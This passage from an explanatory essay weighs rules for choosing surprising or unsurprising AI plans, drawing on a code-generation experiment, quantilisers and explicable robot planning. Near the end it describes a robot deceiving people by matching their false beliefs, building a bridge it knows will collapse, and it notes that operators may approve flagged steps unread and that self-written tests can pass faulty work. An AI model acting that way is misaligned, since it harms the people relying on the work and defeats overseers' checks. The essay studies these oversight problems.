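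The evidence for choosing the most surprising program is fairly weak. In seven of the ten sets, the most and least surprising programs either both succeeded or both failed. In the other three, only the most surprising program succeeded, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.125). When Barnes compared the two rules on 19 tasks, the most surprising program won on nine. It won on six of the eight tasks where the programs' probabilities varied widely, but on only three of the 11 where they were nearly the same. Across 550 correct programs, surprisal had almost no correlation with speed.

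Barnes also divided the programs into quarters by surprisal and reported how often the programs in each quarter beat the reference. The paper's main text gives figures for two of the quarters and for each half. If the quarters are equal in size, readers can calculate the other two figures from these.

| Quarter | Faster than the reference |
|---|---|
| Most surprising | About 47% |
| Second | 81.0% |
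| Third | About 72% |
| Least surprising | 43.9% |

The two middle quarters did much better than either extreme. This result fits Yudkowsky's advice better than it fits a rule of always choosing the most surprising program, although it comes from one model on the easiest level of KernelBench.

The experiment provides little evidence about safety, because it measured only correctness and speed. A program that passed the tests but also did something harmful would have counted as a success. The tests had also removed every incorrect program before the selection began. Barnes notes that the most surprising output overall would be gibberish, and that the rule could perform badly on tasks where the most common solution is the best one.

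*Verification Trap* (2026) warns that filtering programs for correctness can fail if the evidence used to check them shares the mistakes of the AI that wrote them. For example, if an AI that ignores rot designs a bridge and also writes the strength test, the test will pass a beam that is sure to rot.

Barnes's best rule was to time every correct program, which found a fast one in all ten sets without using surprisal. When an AI can measure quality directly and without much compute, it has little reason to treat high or low surprisal as a sign of quality.

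### Surprising to whom?

A solution can be surprising under one distribution and ordinary under another. Move 37 was very unlikely in human play, but AlphaGo had also trained against itself, and the move may have been more likely in that self-play. Suppose its probability there was 1 in 10. A quantiliser with AlphaGo's self-play as its base distribution could then choose the move reliably with q = 0.1. Its expected hidden harm would be at most ten times that of the self-play, but the harm from the self-play might be unknown.

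Robotics researchers have studied how to make plans that people expect. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It can close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has difficulty moving around, breaking the bulbs may be the cheapest plan, but the people in the room would be alarmed. An explicable planner instead looks for the plan with the lowest value of

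cost + α × distance from the plan that a person expects

where α sets how much the person's expectations count.

The robot can't observe those expectations, so it learns them from examples. People watch its plans and say which task each action seems to serve, or mark the action as inexplicable. A statistical model learns to predict these labels, and a plan's explicability is the fraction of its actions that seem to serve some task.

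Zhang and colleagues tested this with a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavier than others, but only the robot could tell which. The plan that took the least effort might leave a heavy block where it was and build the tower on top of it, even if this took more moves. The extra moves looked pointless to human observers. Thirteen people watched videos of a least-effort plan and an explicable plan for each of eight problems.

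| Plan | Actions that made sense to viewers | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 77.8% | 6.92 |
| Explicable | 97.3% | 9.65 |

The problems were ones where the cheapest plan was likely to look odd, so the difference would probably be smaller in everyday use.

Robots can sometimes meet people's expectations without losing efficiency. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) tested a simulated self-driving car on 13 problems. In six of them, no plan was more efficient than the explicable one. For example, the car could signal before changing lanes instead of afterwards. But a delivery robot had to make extra trips because people didn't expect it to carry drinks on the same tray as electronic devices.

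#### Expected, but not too predictable

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) distinguishes explicable behaviour from predictable behaviour. A plan is explicable if it matches any plan a person expects. A predictable plan must also leave the person with as few guesses as possible about what comes next. Explicability is therefore closer to choosing an unsurprising solution, while maximising predictability is closer to choosing the least surprising one.

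An explicable planner can still push explicability too far. With a very large α, it ignores plan cost and picks the plan closest to the expected one. Kulkarni and colleagues search for plans with higher and higher explicability scores, using a model trained on people's ratings. The model explained about 90% of the variation in the ratings for the car and 75% for the delivery robot. A long enough search could find plans that score well only because of the model's errors, and people might find those plans very strange.

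People's expectations also change as they watch. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) gives the example of a robot that unexpectedly flies. Anyone who has seen it fly will expect it to fly again when necessary. People could come to expect a dangerous shortcut in the same way, because the first few attempts went well.

A plan can match people's expectations even when those expectations are wrong. Kulkarni and colleagues mention that a robot could deceive people by conforming to their false beliefs or reinforcing them. For example, an AI might build the timber bridge that people expect, even though it knows that the local timber is rotten and the bridge will collapse.

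The AI could measure a plan's surprisal under both its own distribution and the human one, and treat the plan as unusual if either value is high. A high value under its own distribution might mean that the AI had moved beyond what it understood, while a high value under the human one would mean that its operators needed an explanation. This would catch more strange plans, but it would also stop more good ones, including moves like move 37.

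### Accepting, showing or giving up

Suppose the road in the medicine example floods as well and there is no boat, so the drone is the only plan left. The AI can send the drone, ask someone first, or abandon the delivery.

Accepting an odd step makes most sense when it can't do much harm and a reliable test will show whether it worked. Go moves and GPU kernels in a test environment meet both conditions. A short drone flight nearly does, since people know the main ways it can go wrong. The living willow bridge does not, because its roots might spread along the bank for years after the council approved it.

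Showing the step to a person, as Arbital proposed for non-conservative plans, works only if the person can judge it. An expert who had to approve AlphaGo's moves might well have rejected move 37. Kulkarni and colleagues also point out that a robot can't always communicate. Even when it can, they note, explanations take up people's attention, which may be scarce in an emergency.

If the AI flags the least likely 0.1% of steps, an ordinary project with 10,000 steps will produce about ten warnings. If it flags the least likely 1%, there will be about 100, and people may start approving them without reading them. In his list, Yudkowsky suggests that the operators do a few important steps themselves, if this doesn't slow the machine down too much. In the medicine example, someone could fly the drone.

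Giving up avoids the risks of the odd step but leaves the village without its medicine. Before abandoning a task, the operators could make it easier. In the footbridge example, extending the deadline from one night to a week lowers the probability that a successful solution involves theft from 91% to 1%. The operators could then keep a strict rule against surprising steps and still have a better chance of getting a bridge.
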